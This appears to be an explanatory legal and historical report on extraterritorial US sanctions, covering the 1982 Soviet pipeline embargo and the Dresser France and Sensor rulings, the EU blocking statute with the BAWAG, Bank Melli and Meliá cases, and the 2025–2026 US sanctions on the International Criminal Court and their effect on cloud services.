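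The narrower orders let Washington threaten further penalties. All the companies except Dresser France did other kinds of business with the United States. Shultz pointed out that the government could extend the ban to that business if they shipped more equipment, and he expected the companies to realise this. But the narrower orders also reduced the penalty for a first shipment, and John Brown sent its six turbines two days later.

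Dresser France gained almost nothing. It complained that most of its work was in energy machinery, which the order still covered. Shultz had likewise written to Reagan that the company's only business with the United States was in oil and gas.

### Dresser's lawsuit in Washington

Dresser Industries and Dresser France had sued before the shipment. They argued that the export statute did not let the president control a foreign subsidiary for reasons of foreign policy, as opposed to national security. They also objected that the June rules applied to technology exported before the rules existed, and they pleaded foreign sovereign compulsion because of the French requisition.

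Besides alleging that Dresser had encouraged the French order, the government relied on testimony from the president of the Dresser Compressor Group, the division that included Dresser France. According to the government, this executive had the authority to tell the French company which country's order to follow, and chose to disregard the American one. This account is hard to reconcile with the parent's earlier instruction to stop work. Appleton thought the evidence suggested that the parent had supported its subsidiary's defiance.

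No judge ruled on which of these accounts was correct. On 24 August Judge Thomas Flannery refused to grant the companies a temporary restraining order because they had not shown that they were likely to win or that the Commerce Department's own procedures would treat them unfairly.

The companies asked the department to cancel the denial order and requested a ruling by 30 August. More than a week later the department had not scheduled a hearing, so they returned to court. In *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1982), Judge Joyce Hens Green of the US District Court for the District of Columbia applied the usual test for emergency relief, which depends on whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without relief, whether relief would harm others, and where the public interest lies.

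Green found that the companies did not have a strong case on the merits and that irreparable harm was not certain while the department could still cancel the order itself. She gave most weight to the "potential for profound harm" to American foreign policy if a court suspended the penalty. She wrote that an injunction would help only the companies and those who did business with them. But she accepted that the administrative remedy would be meaningless if it came too late, and ordered the department to hold its hearing by 17 September.

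The department upheld the narrowed order on 1 November, and three days later the court refused another injunction. Neither court ruling decided whether the United States had jurisdiction over Dresser France. That question would have been difficult, because the government's case depended on treating a company formed in France as American. *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1983), a note on the case from the American Society of International Law, cites a treaty between the United States and France under which each country's companies are those formed under its laws.

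For a company caught between two states, the timing mattered more than the unanswered legal question. The penalty took effect within hours, and the courts left it in place while the arguments continued. Dresser needed a quick ruling in its favour to keep its American supplies, and had no prospect of one.

### The Dutch court's ruling in Sensor

A Dutch court did decide whether the June rules were valid. Sensor Nederland, a company in The Hague with an American parent in Houston, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones to a French buyer, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles. Geophones detect ground vibrations and help locate oil and gas. These had nothing to do with the pipeline, but they were going to the Soviet Union, and the June rules also covered exploration equipment. Sensor said the embargo prevented it from delivering, and the buyer asked the president of the district court in The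 Hague for an urgent order.

The judge ruled on 17 September 1982. Dutch law governed the contract, but a Dutch court could sometimes take account of another state's mandatory rules if the case was closely enough connected with that state and the rules did not go beyond what international law allowed. The judge therefore tested the possible grounds for American jurisdiction in the judgment, reported as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992).

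The nationality principle did not give the United States jurisdiction over Sensor, which was a Dutch company because it was formed under Dutch law. The United States had accepted that test of nationality in a treaty with the Netherlands. The judge thought the answer might differ for a rule aimed at Americans who set up foreign companies to evade the embargo, but the June rules were not limited to such people.

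The judge also rejected the protective principle, holding that it covered interests such as a state's security or creditworthiness, not the foreign policy aims of the embargo. The remaining ground was the sale's possible effects on American territory, but the judge could not see how a non-American company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects there.

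Sensor therefore had no excuse. The judge ordered it to deliver the geophones or pay 10,000 guilders for each day of delay.

The Dutch judge could not avoid ruling on the embargo's legality as easily as the French court could in the Fruehauf case, because Sensor gave the embargo as its reason for breaking the contract. The buyer's signed contract was also enough to get a court order for delivery of the goods, without a lawsuit by a minority shareholder or a requisition by a minister.

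A single judge made the ruling in urgent proceedings, and it did not bind any American court, although Dresser's lawyers cited it in Washington that autumn. It dealt with the weakest kind of American claim, which rested only on who owned the company. It did not settle how a Dutch court would treat American parts, or technology whose buyer had promised to follow American export rules.

### The European Community's objections and the American reply

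The European Community (1982) had addressed those harder cases in the legal comments it delivered to the State and Commerce departments on 12 August. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not regulate European companies merely because they used American designs. On subsidiaries, it relied on the International Court of Justice's 1970 judgment in the *Barcelona Traction* case, which gave most weight to where a company was formed and had its registered office.

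That judgment helps Europe less than the Community suggested, because it concerned which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, not which state may regulate it. Appleton also quotes the court as saying that "no absolute test" of a company's connection with a state had found general acceptance. The US government built its case on this uncertainty, arguing that actual control mattered more than where a company was registered, and that the parent company in Dallas controlled Dresser France.

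The government's position also depended on the export statute, which covered "any person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" without defining the phrase. The government argued that if Congress had meant to include foreign subsidiaries, American courts had to apply the statute even where it conflicted with international law. Perlow notes the difficulty that Congress had defined a "United States person" elsewhere in the Act to include foreign subsidiaries under American control, but had used that term in the rules against foreign boycotts, not in the section on foreign policy controls.

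Washington had a better argument against licensees such as Alsthom, because they had consented to its rules. Alsthom had promised General Electric that it would follow American export regulations, expressly including later "amendments and changes", so it could hardly complain that it had never expected the rules to change. The lawyers also argued more generally that if the United States may forbid an export altogether, it may allow the export on conditions that still apply once the goods are abroad.

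The Community answered that a private company could not sign away its own state's right to object, whatever it had promised a supplier. It added that the US government, by encouraging such clauses, was using private contracts to get around the limits that international law placed on it. It also pointed out that American law discouraged companies from submitting to foreign boycotts, even voluntarily.

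These answers are persuasive about the ban but less so about the denial orders. A promise to General Electric did not give Washington authority over a factory in France. But no state has a general duty to let its companies supply a particular foreign customer, and the denial orders mostly barred Americans from doing so. Europe's real complaint about the orders was that they withheld trade to punish conduct that was lawful in Europe. International law was much less clear about whether a state could do that than about who may regulate a French factory.

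*In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) cites a draft restatement of American foreign relations law that let the United States regulate foreign subsidiaries under American control if the regulation was reasonable. However, the United States could not forbid what the subsidiary's own state required, or require what that state forbade. Under this rule, the French requisition would have protected Dresser France, but a government's encouragement alone would not have protected any company. The draft was not binding, but it suggests why companies wanted formal orders.

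After the dispute, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam defended the American position mainly by pointing out that successive administrations had asserted jurisdiction over subsidiaries and licensees when important interests were at stake. He treated the conflict as a policy disagreement to be solved by diplomacy, and promised more consultation.

### The settlement of November 1982

Diplomacy had ended the sanctions. In a radio address on 13 November, Reagan announced he was lifting them because the allies had reached "substantial agreement" on economic policy towards the Soviet Union. He said they would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternative sources of energy, and would work to restrict credit to the Soviet Union and strengthen existing controls on strategic technology.

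The allies did not cancel the gas contracts they had already signed or stop the pipeline. The Commerce Department withdrew its December 1981 and June 1982 rules, and compressors and turbines no longer needed individual licences. It kept controls on manufacturing equipment and new technologies.

Within three hours, France's foreign ministry said that France was "not a party" to the agreement, although the White House thought France had seemed to endorse the terms all week. According to Perlow, the French were angry that Reagan had announced the agreement and the end of the sanctions together. France held that the sanctions were illegal and that Washington should drop them without getting anything in return, but Reagan needed to show that he had got something for ending them.

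West Germany's conservatives had been more willing to bargain. On 15 September Manfred Wörner, a leading Christian Democrat then in opposition, proposed a common Western policy with credit only on market terms, tighter technology controls and permanent consultation. Richard Pipes of the National Security Council staff noted with approval that the statement did not criticise the American sanctions, and warned that softening them would undercut Washington's German friends. The Christian Democrats took office two weeks later, which gave Washington a more sympathetic government in Bonn before the final talks.

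The dispute caused little visible delay to the pipeline. Deliveries under the new contracts began in 1984, as planned, but the first deliveries could go through existing pipelines, so the on-time start does not rule out a delay caused by the sanctions. The June ban lasted less than five months, so it did not test the CIA's forecast of a year's delay in reaching nearly full volume, which had assumed that the sanctions would continue.

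### Did the sanctions achieve anything?

Appleton called the sanctions an "overwhelming failure", and they did fail in their stated aim. Reagan imposed them to bring about reconciliation in Poland, but martial law was still in force there when he lifted them. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1983 that the dispute appeared to have damaged the alliance, while the Soviet Union seemed "little affected". The CIA had warned in August 1982 that the sanctions had made finishing the pipeline a matter of Soviet national prestige and given Moscow a chance to divide the West.

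A more favourable view is that Reagan traded a ban he could not enforce for a common policy on trade with the Soviet bloc. The Congressional Research Service (1982) had described two camps in Washington. One wanted to stop or delay the pipeline, and the other accepted it and wanted to make Western Europe less vulnerable to a gas cut-off. The November agreement paused new gas contracts and provided for a study of other sources, which gave the second camp much of what it wanted.

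It is doubtful how much of this the sanctions achieved. The allies had already discussed credit at the Versailles summit in June, and Wörner's proposals suggest that some Europeans favoured a tougher policy for their own reasons. The sanctions may have sped up the talks, but the talks produced mostly a promise to study and consult, which France would not admit to having made.

It is also possible that the penalties were effective but too damaging to keep. They certainly hurt the European companies, and Baldrige's figures imply that the losses were serious. But the penalties did not deter the first shipments. Nuovo Pignone, John Brown and AEG-Kanis all shipped after seeing what had happened to Dresser France.

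No one knows whether a second round would have gone the same way. John Brown still lacked rotors for its other 15 turbines, and Shultz could still use his threat of a wider ban. The sanctions ended before the rotor shortage or the threat had much time to work.

The cost to the United States is clearer, though estimates vary. A House committee estimated that the country lost more than $850 million in export sales of pipeline equipment and at least 25,000 jobs, and thought indirect losses were probably as large. Foreign customers might also avoid American suppliers, since a president could suddenly cancel their contracts. The committee called actions under the export statute possibly the "single greatest hindrance to U.S. exports".

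The United States therefore failed to stop the shipments but gained a modest diplomatic agreement. The denial orders showed that it could impose heavy costs on European companies, but was reluctant to do so for long when the companies were from allied countries and American exporters shared the losses.

### The contract-sanctity rule of 1985

The exporters' complaint had more influence on Congress than Europe's legal objections did. The export statute was due to expire in September 1983, and the debate over its renewal was partly about "contract sanctity", the principle that new controls should not break existing contracts. Farmers had already won some protection through a law, passed after the pipeline dispute, that exempted agricultural exports from new controls if the contract required delivery within 270 days.

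The Reagan administration proposed a similar 270-day exemption for other goods, unless the president found an "overriding national interest". The House bill would have gone further, protecting existing contracts in most cases and stopping the president from applying foreign policy controls abroad unless Congress passed a law allowing it. The Senate committee also wanted to protect contracts under the export statute, but proposed letting the president break them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

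European governments lobbied hard during this debate. The Community sent another protest in April 1983, in unusually strong language, and Britain asked the Senate to remove a provision that would have extended American law abroad.

The Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985 adopted contract sanctity but left in place the president's claim to authority over foreign subsidiaries. A president who imposed controls for foreign policy reasons could not stop exports or re-exports under a contract signed before he told Congress of his plans. To override this rule, he had to certify that a breach of the peace posed a "serious and direct threat to the strategic interest of the United States", that breaking the contracts would help to remedy the situation, and that the controls would last only as long as the threat.

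This rule would have protected Dresser France in 1982, because it had signed its contract before the ban. It would also have protected General Electric's signed rotor sales, unless Reagan had certified that martial law in Poland met the test. But it would not have helped a subsidiary that wanted to accept a new Soviet order the day after the announcement.

The rule also covered only one of the president's powers, and did not apply to export controls for national security or to the emergency powers that the Senate committee had wanted to use for breaking contracts. In January 1986 Reagan used those emergency powers to impose sanctions on Libya and forbade Americans to carry out contracts for industrial and government projects there.

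## The EU blocking statute: what it forbids and why companies comply with US sanctions anyway

In 1996 Congress passed two laws to penalise foreign companies, even those with no American owner, supplier or licence. The Helms-Burton Act targeted companies that used property confiscated in Cuba, and the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act targeted those that made large investments in Iranian or Libyan oil and gas. Such measures, known as secondary sanctions, penalise foreigners for business done entirely outside the United States, usually by shutting them out of American markets and banks.

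The European Union responded on 22 November 1996 with *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96*, known as the blocking statute. During the pipeline dispute, France and Britain had each used a national law, while West Germany and Italy had issued no order. The regulation, by contrast, applies directly in every member state, so a company in Milan has the same duties as one in Lyon.

### What the regulation requires

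The regulation covers only the US laws listed in its annex, and leaves European companies free to obey any other American sanctions. Its main rules are these:

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission can add foreign laws to the annex or remove them, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. |
| 2 | Anyone whose financial interests a listed law affects must tell the Commission within 30 days. Directors and managers must report for companies. |
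| 4 | Nobody in the EU may recognise or enforce a foreign judgment or official decision based on a listed law. |
| 5 | Nobody whom the regulation covers may comply with a listed law, directly or through a subsidiary, without the Commission's permission. |
| 6 | Anyone who loses money because of a listed law can recover it, with legal costs, from whoever caused the loss. |
| 9 | Each member state sets its own penalties, which must be "effective, proportional and dissuasive". |

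Article 5 covers deliberate omissions as well as actions, so a company may not let a Cuban contract lapse because of the embargo. The European Commission's *Guidance Note* (2018) also treats asking Washington for a licence as compliance, because the applicant would be accepting American authority over it. A company may still ask American officials what the sanctions cover, but it needs the Commission's permission to apply for a licence like those the Treasury granted in 1974, which let American companies' subsidiaries in Canada and Argentina sell to Cuba.

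If an American wins damages in Florida because a Spanish company used confiscated land in Cuba, Article 6 lets the Spanish company sue in Spain to get its money back. The court can order the seizure and sale of the defendant's European assets, including shares in EU companies. The article is much less useful when the US government itself caused the loss, because the European jurisdiction rules that now apply to these lawsuits do not cover a state's liability for its official acts.

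### American subsidiaries and branches in Europe

The regulation fully binds an American company's European subsidiary. The European Commission treats a company as European if it was formed under a member state's law and has its registered office, central administration or main place of business in the Union, whoever owns it. A branch of an American company falls outside the regulation because it is legally part of its parent. An American bank's Frankfurt branch may therefore follow the Iran sanctions, but the regulation forbids its German subsidiary to do so.

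Article 11 also covers EU nationals who live in the Union and anyone else who acts there in a professional capacity. On that wording, the Frankfurt branch manager could personally break the regulation by carrying out an instruction that the branch was free to follow. The Commission's answer on branches does not address this problem.

Since 2018 the annex has included a 2012 American law that forbids foreign subsidiaries owned or controlled by Americans to deal with Iran, and puts the penalty on the American parent. Washington had claimed similar authority over foreign subsidiaries in the Dresser France case. The United States permitted such business after the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, then withdrew the permission in 2018. If an American company's French subsidiary sells to an Iranian customer, the parent now risks an American fine. If the subsidiary refuses to sell because of the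 American ban, it breaks European law.

### The settlement of 1998

The EU also challenged the Helms-Burton Act at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States was ready to argue that national security exempted the act from trade rules, and a ruling on that argument could have harmed the young organisation whichever side won. In April 1997 the two sides agreed to suspend the case and negotiate.

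The EU and the United States reached a political understanding in London in May 1998. The Clinton administration waived the Iran sanctions for the French oil company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners, which had agreed to invest about $2 billion in South Pars, a huge Iranian gas field. According to the European Commission, Washington also suspended parts of its Cuba sanctions under a memorandum, for as long as its allies continued their "stepped up efforts to promote democracy". The EU agreed to discourage investment in unlawfully confiscated property if Congress relaxed the visa bans in the Helms-Burton Act, but Congress never did.

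It is hard to measure how much the blocking statute contributed to this result. Clinton had first suspended the Helms-Burton lawsuits in July 1996, four months before the EU adopted the statute, and the WTO case gave Washington a separate reason to settle. The statute made it harder for European governments to abandon Total, since they had made it illegal for the company to obey the sanctions. But Washington did not punish Total, so those governments never had to show how they would respond.

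### BAWAG and the record of national penalties

The best-known attempt to penalise a company concerned the Austrian bank BAWAG in 2007. BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers so that its American buyer, the investment firm Cerberus, would not break the US embargo on Cuba. The closures caused a public outcry, and the foreign minister, Ursula Plassnik, insisted that American law did not apply in Austria. The government opened proceedings under the blocking statute. The US authorities then granted an exemption, BAWAG took the customers back, and Austria dropped the case.

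BAWAG's case resembled the dispute over Wal-Mart's pyjamas in Canada. In both cases, a local company under American ownership refused business so openly that ministers had to respond, and it reversed its decision before anyone fined it. Washington could also grant BAWAG's exemption with little effect on the embargo, because only a hundred Austrian bank accounts were involved. Austria's threat might have achieved less if the customer had been an Iranian oil company.

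The BAWAG case is unusual mainly because a government acted at all. *Defending Justice*, a legal brief by Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group that wants the EU to use the statute more, reports that member states apply it differently and have not enforced it vigorously. No large fine for obeying American sanctions is publicly known.

A company that breaks Article 5 is usually also a victim of the American sanctions, so fining it would add to the harm the regulation was supposed to prevent. Governments also have little reason to punish a large employer for protecting its American business, particularly if the customer it dropped was foreign.

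### The Iran listing of 2018

Total, which had won the 1998 waiver, was working in South Pars again when President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018. The Commission responded on 6 June by adding the Iran sanctions being reimposed to the statute's annex. The change took effect on 7 August, the day the first sanctions resumed, and covered contracts that companies had already signed.

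Most of the large European companies in Iran left or stopped taking new business anyway. Total gave up a 50.1 per cent stake in a gas project worth about $5 billion. The carmakers PSA, Renault and Daimler, the engineering group Siemens and the shipping line Maersk also withdrew or wound down operations there. Airbus had delivered only three of the 100 aircraft Iran Air had ordered, and it could not deliver the rest without American export licences because its planes contained many American parts. The EU's trade in goods with Iran fell from roughly €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019, largely because European refiners stopped buying Iranian oil.

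Total had explained its position in May, before the new listing. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing operations, and it had more than $10 billion of capital invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the new Iranian project. Total would probably have made the same decision even if a European fine had been certain, unless the fine had been enormous.

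Article 5 also allowed companies to leave Iran for commercial reasons. The European Commission told them that they were free to stay or leave "on the basis of their assessment of the economic situation". A company could therefore leave because no bank would handle its payments, even though the banks had refused because of the American sanctions. Once enough banks, insurers and shippers had withdrawn, almost any exporter had a genuine commercial reason to leave.

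European governments asked Washington to exempt their companies, as it had exempted Total in 1998, but Washington refused almost all their requests. France, Germany and Britain set up a payments company called INSTEX in 2019 to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its shareholders closed it in 2023.

The conflict between European and American law over Iran has since narrowed. Steptoe's *The EU Reimposes Nuclear Related Sanctions on Iran* reports that the EU restored its own wide-ranging sanctions on 29 September 2025, after the United Nations had restored its nuclear sanctions. If EU law forbids a sale, a company no longer needs US sanctions as a reason to refuse it. The 2018 listing now matters mainly for business that European sanctions still allow.

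### Bank Melli and the telephone contracts

The most important court case on the statute concerned the phone and internet lines that Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank, used in Germany. Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, supplied them under several contracts. The bank had always paid on time, and its German business could not operate without the lines.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the American sanctions on the bank took effect on 5 November 2018. Eleven days later Telekom cancelled all its contracts with the bank with immediate effect. It did the same to at least four other companies in Germany that had links to Iran and were on the American sanctions list. On 28 November a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the contracts running until the normal notice periods ended, some of which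 ran until January 2021. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without giving a reason.

Bank Melli sued to keep the contracts in force, arguing that Telekom was terminating them only to obey the American sanctions. The Hamburg appeal court asked the Court of Justice how to apply Article 5.

A court in Cologne had decided that the article did not apply because no American official had ordered Telekom to cancel. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, because sanctions often work through the threat of penalties alone. If the ban covered only compliance with a specific American order, it would miss most of the conduct the EU wanted to stop.

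Proving the motive was harder. Under German rules, the bank would have had to prove everything, but the evidence lay in Telekom's own files and might be covered by business secrecy. The judges therefore divided the task:

1. A company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without stating its reasons.
2. If the customer sues, it must point to evidence that suggests, at first sight, that the company was complying with a listed American law.
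3. If all the available evidence points that way, the company must prove that it had another motive.
4. If the company fails to do so, and has no permission from the Commission, it has broken Article 5. German law then makes the cancellation void.

Telekom would have found the third step difficult, because it had cancelled within days of the sanctions and had treated other listed customers the same way. The ruling also makes it harder for a European company to hide its motive, since it may have to explain why it cancelled if the customer sues. Its defence would be much easier if that customer had a long record of late payments.

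### How a court weighs losses in America

If a cancellation is void, the company must keep serving the customer, perhaps at the risk of American penalties. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised that this restricted Telekom's freedom to run its business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. A national court may therefore keep the contract in force only if doing so would not affect the company disproportionately.

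The court has to weigh the purpose of the blocking statute against both the probability and the size of losses in America. Deutsche Telekom's group earned about half its turnover in the United States, which indicates how much it could lose in the worst case, but the Hamburg court also had to consider how likely Washington was to punish the group for providing one bank's telephone service. Suppose the group stood to lose €1 billion but the risk was one in a thousand. The expected loss would be €1 million, although a judge might still give extra weight to a small chance of ruin.

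Telekom had also not asked the Commission for permission to comply, which the judges considered relevant because the company had passed up a chance to avoid the conflict. They told the Hamburg court not to count any fine Germany might impose, since whoever set the fine would have to take into account that the termination of the contract had been cancelled.

That fine could be at most €500,000. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States almost $9 billion for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The American case was unusually strong because the payments had passed through New York, and few companies will ever face a penalty of that size. But the difference between the two risks explains why lawyers worry more about US penalties than German ones.

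Reuters' *EU firms can scrap Iran deals if U.S. sanctions' costs too high* (2021) emphasised that the ruling let companies end Iran deals if keeping them would cost too much, while the court's own press release led with the customer's right to rely on the ban in a civil lawsuit. Both descriptions are accurate. The outcome depends heavily on which company the customer sues, and the statute binds companies most tightly when they have little to lose from American sanctions. A small exporter with no American business would struggle to show disproportionate loss, while a multinational with large American sales has a better chance.

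Even a successful lawsuit mainly protects services that a customer already has. Bank Melli, like the French directors of Fruehauf-France, had existing contracts to defend. Article 5 also forbids companies from refusing new customers because of listed sanctions, but a new customer would have no contract for a court to keep in force.

### Permission to comply

A company can avoid this kind of lawsuit by getting the Commission's permission to obey the American law. It must show that disobeying it would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU. The company remains bound by Article 5 while it waits for an answer.

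The Commission adopted a list of factors for these decisions in 2018. They include a risk of bankruptcy, an American investigation already under way, the loss of essential supplies that the company cannot replace, and a substantial link with the United States, such as an American parent company. A European subsidiary of an American group may therefore have a better claim to permission than a purely European competitor. The Commission also considers whether the company could reasonably have avoided or limited the damage by other means, which would weaken its case.

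The customer has almost no part in this process. The Commission does not publish the permissions it grants. In 2020 it allowed Clearstream, which holds securities for investors, to withhold dividends from IFIC Holding, a German company on the American sanctions list. IFIC sued the Commission and lost. According to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission did not have to consider IFIC's interests, look for a less harmful solution or give the company a hearing.

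The General Court confirmed in December 2025 that sanctioned customers have no role in the procedure by which the Commission permits companies to follow American sanctions. It also accepted that permission could exceptionally apply to past conduct, although it had held in IFIC's case that permission ran only from the date the Commission granted it. Retroactive permission could weaken a lawsuit by a customer the company has already cut off. Bank Melli could test Telekom's motives in open court, but a company with the Commission's permission can admit that it is following American sanctions.

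### Meliá leaves Cuba in 2026

The statute faced another test in 2026 in Cuba, the subject of its original annex. President Trump's Executive Order 14404 increased the pressure on foreign companies there. Cuba announced that Visa and Mastercard transactions had stopped on 6 June because a foreign partner would no longer process them, according to Acento's *Sanciones de EEUU a Cuba* (2026). Around the same time, the Spanish hotel group Meliá, which had worked in Cuba for 36 years, pulled back from 15 hotels.

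On 13 July Washington blacklisted Cuba's tourism ministry. A week later Meliá announced that it would leave Cuba, citing "significant operational, legal, economic and financial difficulties" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Spanish hotel chain Meliá leaving Cuba due to sanctions*). It stopped operating its last 34 hotels there on 24 July. Meliá had managed them through a Portuguese subsidiary, according to *Meliá Concludes Exit from Cuba, Halts Operations at 34 Hotels* (Morales, 2026), so the EU blocking statute covered both the parent and the subsidiary.

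Meliá had real commercial reasons to leave Cuba, where an American blockade had caused an energy shortage and tourism was declining. But *Meliá Faces Uncertainty Over Its Cuban Hotels* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that Meliá's chief executive, Gabriel Escarrer, had also said publicly that the group was following the US State Department's guidelines. Under the Bank Melli ruling, a Cuban hotel owner could use that remark as evidence that Meliá was complying with American sanctions.

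It is less certain whether this would break Article 5. The annex names the main Cuban embargo laws and covers actions based on them, but the Commission last changed it in 2018, long before the executive order. A court would have to decide whether the order rests on one of the listed laws or on a separate American power not listed there.

Spain shows why a national penalty is unlikely in any case, since the government would have to prosecute the companies it has promised to protect. *Spain Vows to Protect Its Businesses in Cuba Against U.S. Sanctions* (Morales, 2026) reports that in September the foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, rejected the extraterritorial sanctions and promised to defend Spanish companies in Cuba. Two months later the US Treasury explained that the risk of sanctions extended to investors who lived in Europe and had no American citizenship or business. *Cubans in Europe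 Investing in Cuba May Face U.S. Sanctions* (Martinez, 2026) reports that this included Cubans living in Spain.

### Symbol, bargaining tool or ground for a lawsuit

The departures from Iran and Cuba support the view that the statute is mostly symbolic. TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps* argues that the EU cannot make its companies put European law ahead of access to American markets. In principle, large enough penalties could do this, but governments have been unwilling to impose even modest ones. Harsher fines would also make either choice expensive for companies unless the EU protected them from American retaliation.

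A more favourable view is that the statute was always meant to help European diplomats negotiate exemptions. The 1998 settlement fits this account, since Washington waived the sanctions on Total and the EU never had to enforce Article 5. The failure in 2018 suggests that the statute's bargaining value depends on what Washington wants. Clinton had doubts about the laws Congress had passed and wanted to avoid a trade dispute, whereas Trump had chosen to restore the Iran sanctions himself. European companies were also already leaving Iran before the new listing took effect, so a threat to make them stay was not very believable.

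The case for private lawsuits is stronger, though narrower. Governments can ignore a breach for political reasons, but a customer about to lose its telephone lines has a strong reason to sue. A judgment would also give a company a better, though still uncertain, defence in the United States. In *Brodie*, the American court said that blocking statutes did not order anyone to trade with Cuba, but a German judgment requiring Telekom to keep particular lines open would be a specific order.

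Other European laws can protect a customer more directly than the blocking statute. In June 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on a Slovenian bank that had refused to open a basic account for a man on an American sanctions list. According to This Month in EU Sanctions (2026), a legal newsletter, the judges held that member states may not require banks to refuse such an account solely because the applicant is on a foreign list. The bank must assess the individual risk. The customer did not need to show that the American law was in the blocking statute's annex. However, the ruling covers only consumers and basic accounts, so it does not give a sanctioned company a general right to buy services.

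The Commission has not fixed the statute's main weaknesses. In 2021 it said it would consider amending the statute to deter foreign sanctions more effectively and reduce companies' compliance costs. Respondents to its consultation suggested enforcement at EU level, which would have reduced the differences between member states. Al-Haq reported in April 2025 that the EU had still not adopted a reform.

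The annex has not changed since August 2018. On 4 December 2026 the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, would not say whether the Commission would add the American sanctions on the International Criminal Court to it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. Until it does, Article 5 does not forbid European companies from cutting off the court to comply with those sanctions.

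## American cloud and AI services abroad: orders that take effect at a distance, 2025–2026

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. At the beginning of 2025, more than 90 per cent of its work relied directly or indirectly on American companies, according to an ICC official cited in James Patrick Sexton's *US sanctions against the ICC* (Asser Institute, 2026). Some of those companies supply email, software and payment services, which they can switch off from the United States.

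In the earlier disputes, the host state usually had the goods within reach, such as trailers in a French factory or finished turbines near Glasgow. A cloud service can't be finished and stored like those goods. The provider supplies it continuously, and each login may depend on account records, licence checks and security updates that its staff manage in another country. If a Dutch judge replaced the directors of an American provider's local subsidiary, the new directors would control the subsidiary's contracts and sales staff but might not be able to reopen any closed accounts.

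### Sanctions on the ICC and its officials

President Trump signed Executive Order 14203 on 6 February 2025, less than three months after the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the ICC. EJIL:Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) explains that Washington rejects any international court's power to try citizens of a state that has not accepted that court's authority. But the ICC's treaty also covers crimes on a member state's territory, whoever commits them.

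The US first sanctioned the ICC's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By the end of 2025 it had also sanctioned two deputy prosecutors and eight judges, according to Middle East Eye's *Spain's Sanchez asks EU to block US sanctions on ICC*. Agence Europe reported that Judge Nicolas Guillou told journalists the sanctions barred him from entering the United States and froze his assets, but that their main element was a ban on Americans and American companies providing him with services. Another judge, Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, said she could no longer use her credit card, Western Union or Uber.

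OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026) records that the US Treasury added the ICC's president, Tomoko Akane, to its sanctions list in August 2026. On 9 October it added the ICC itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC."

The institution has six months to wind down its dealings, with exemptions for certain services, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026). One of the temporary licences expires on 7 April 2027. Sexton warns that Washington can withdraw the licences at any time, and that many companies will already be looking for a way out because the financial and reputational risk is too great.

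The executive order binds only "US persons", so it does not directly cover the Irish subsidiary through which Microsoft sells to European customers. But the Irish company sells a service that its American parent builds and maintains, and the parent may not provide it to anyone on the list. Washington therefore only has to give an order to an American company, which is its least disputed power, and doesn't need the claim over foreign subsidiaries that a Dutch judge rejected in the Sensor case.

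### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported, citing ICC staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many European politicians took this as proof that an American president could shut down a European institution's computers.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in June that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. These statements do not contradict the staff's main point, because Microsoft could have kept serving the ICC as an institution while one official lost his account. Neither statement establishes whether Microsoft or the ICC's own administrators closed the account, or how much choice the ICC had.

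Microsoft told The New York Times that month that it had since changed its policies, and that it had not suspended the email of four judges whom the US had just sanctioned. The judges were under the same ban on services as Khan. Microsoft has not explained its reasoning in public, but it may have decided that its customer was the ICC, which was not yet on the sanctions list, rather than the judges who used the accounts. If so, that reasoning stopped applying in October 2026, when the US listed the ICC itself. Since then Microsoft has had to rely on the licences to keep serving the court.

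The ICC was already preparing for this possibility. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a company the German government owns. An institution that runs such software on its own servers can keep using it even if the supplier has to end the contract. But the ICC also needs payments, travel bookings and other services, and Sexton considers a complete break with American suppliers nearly impossible.

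### Requests to block the sanctions

Five days after Trump signed the executive order, Mounir Satouri, a French member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission to use the blocking statute to protect the ICC (Paquiry, *Mounir Satouri urges European Commission to commit to protecting International Criminal Court*). That would mean adding the sanctions to the statute's annex. The European Parliament repeated the request in resolutions that July and September, and the Dutch parliament asked its government to work for the same thing.

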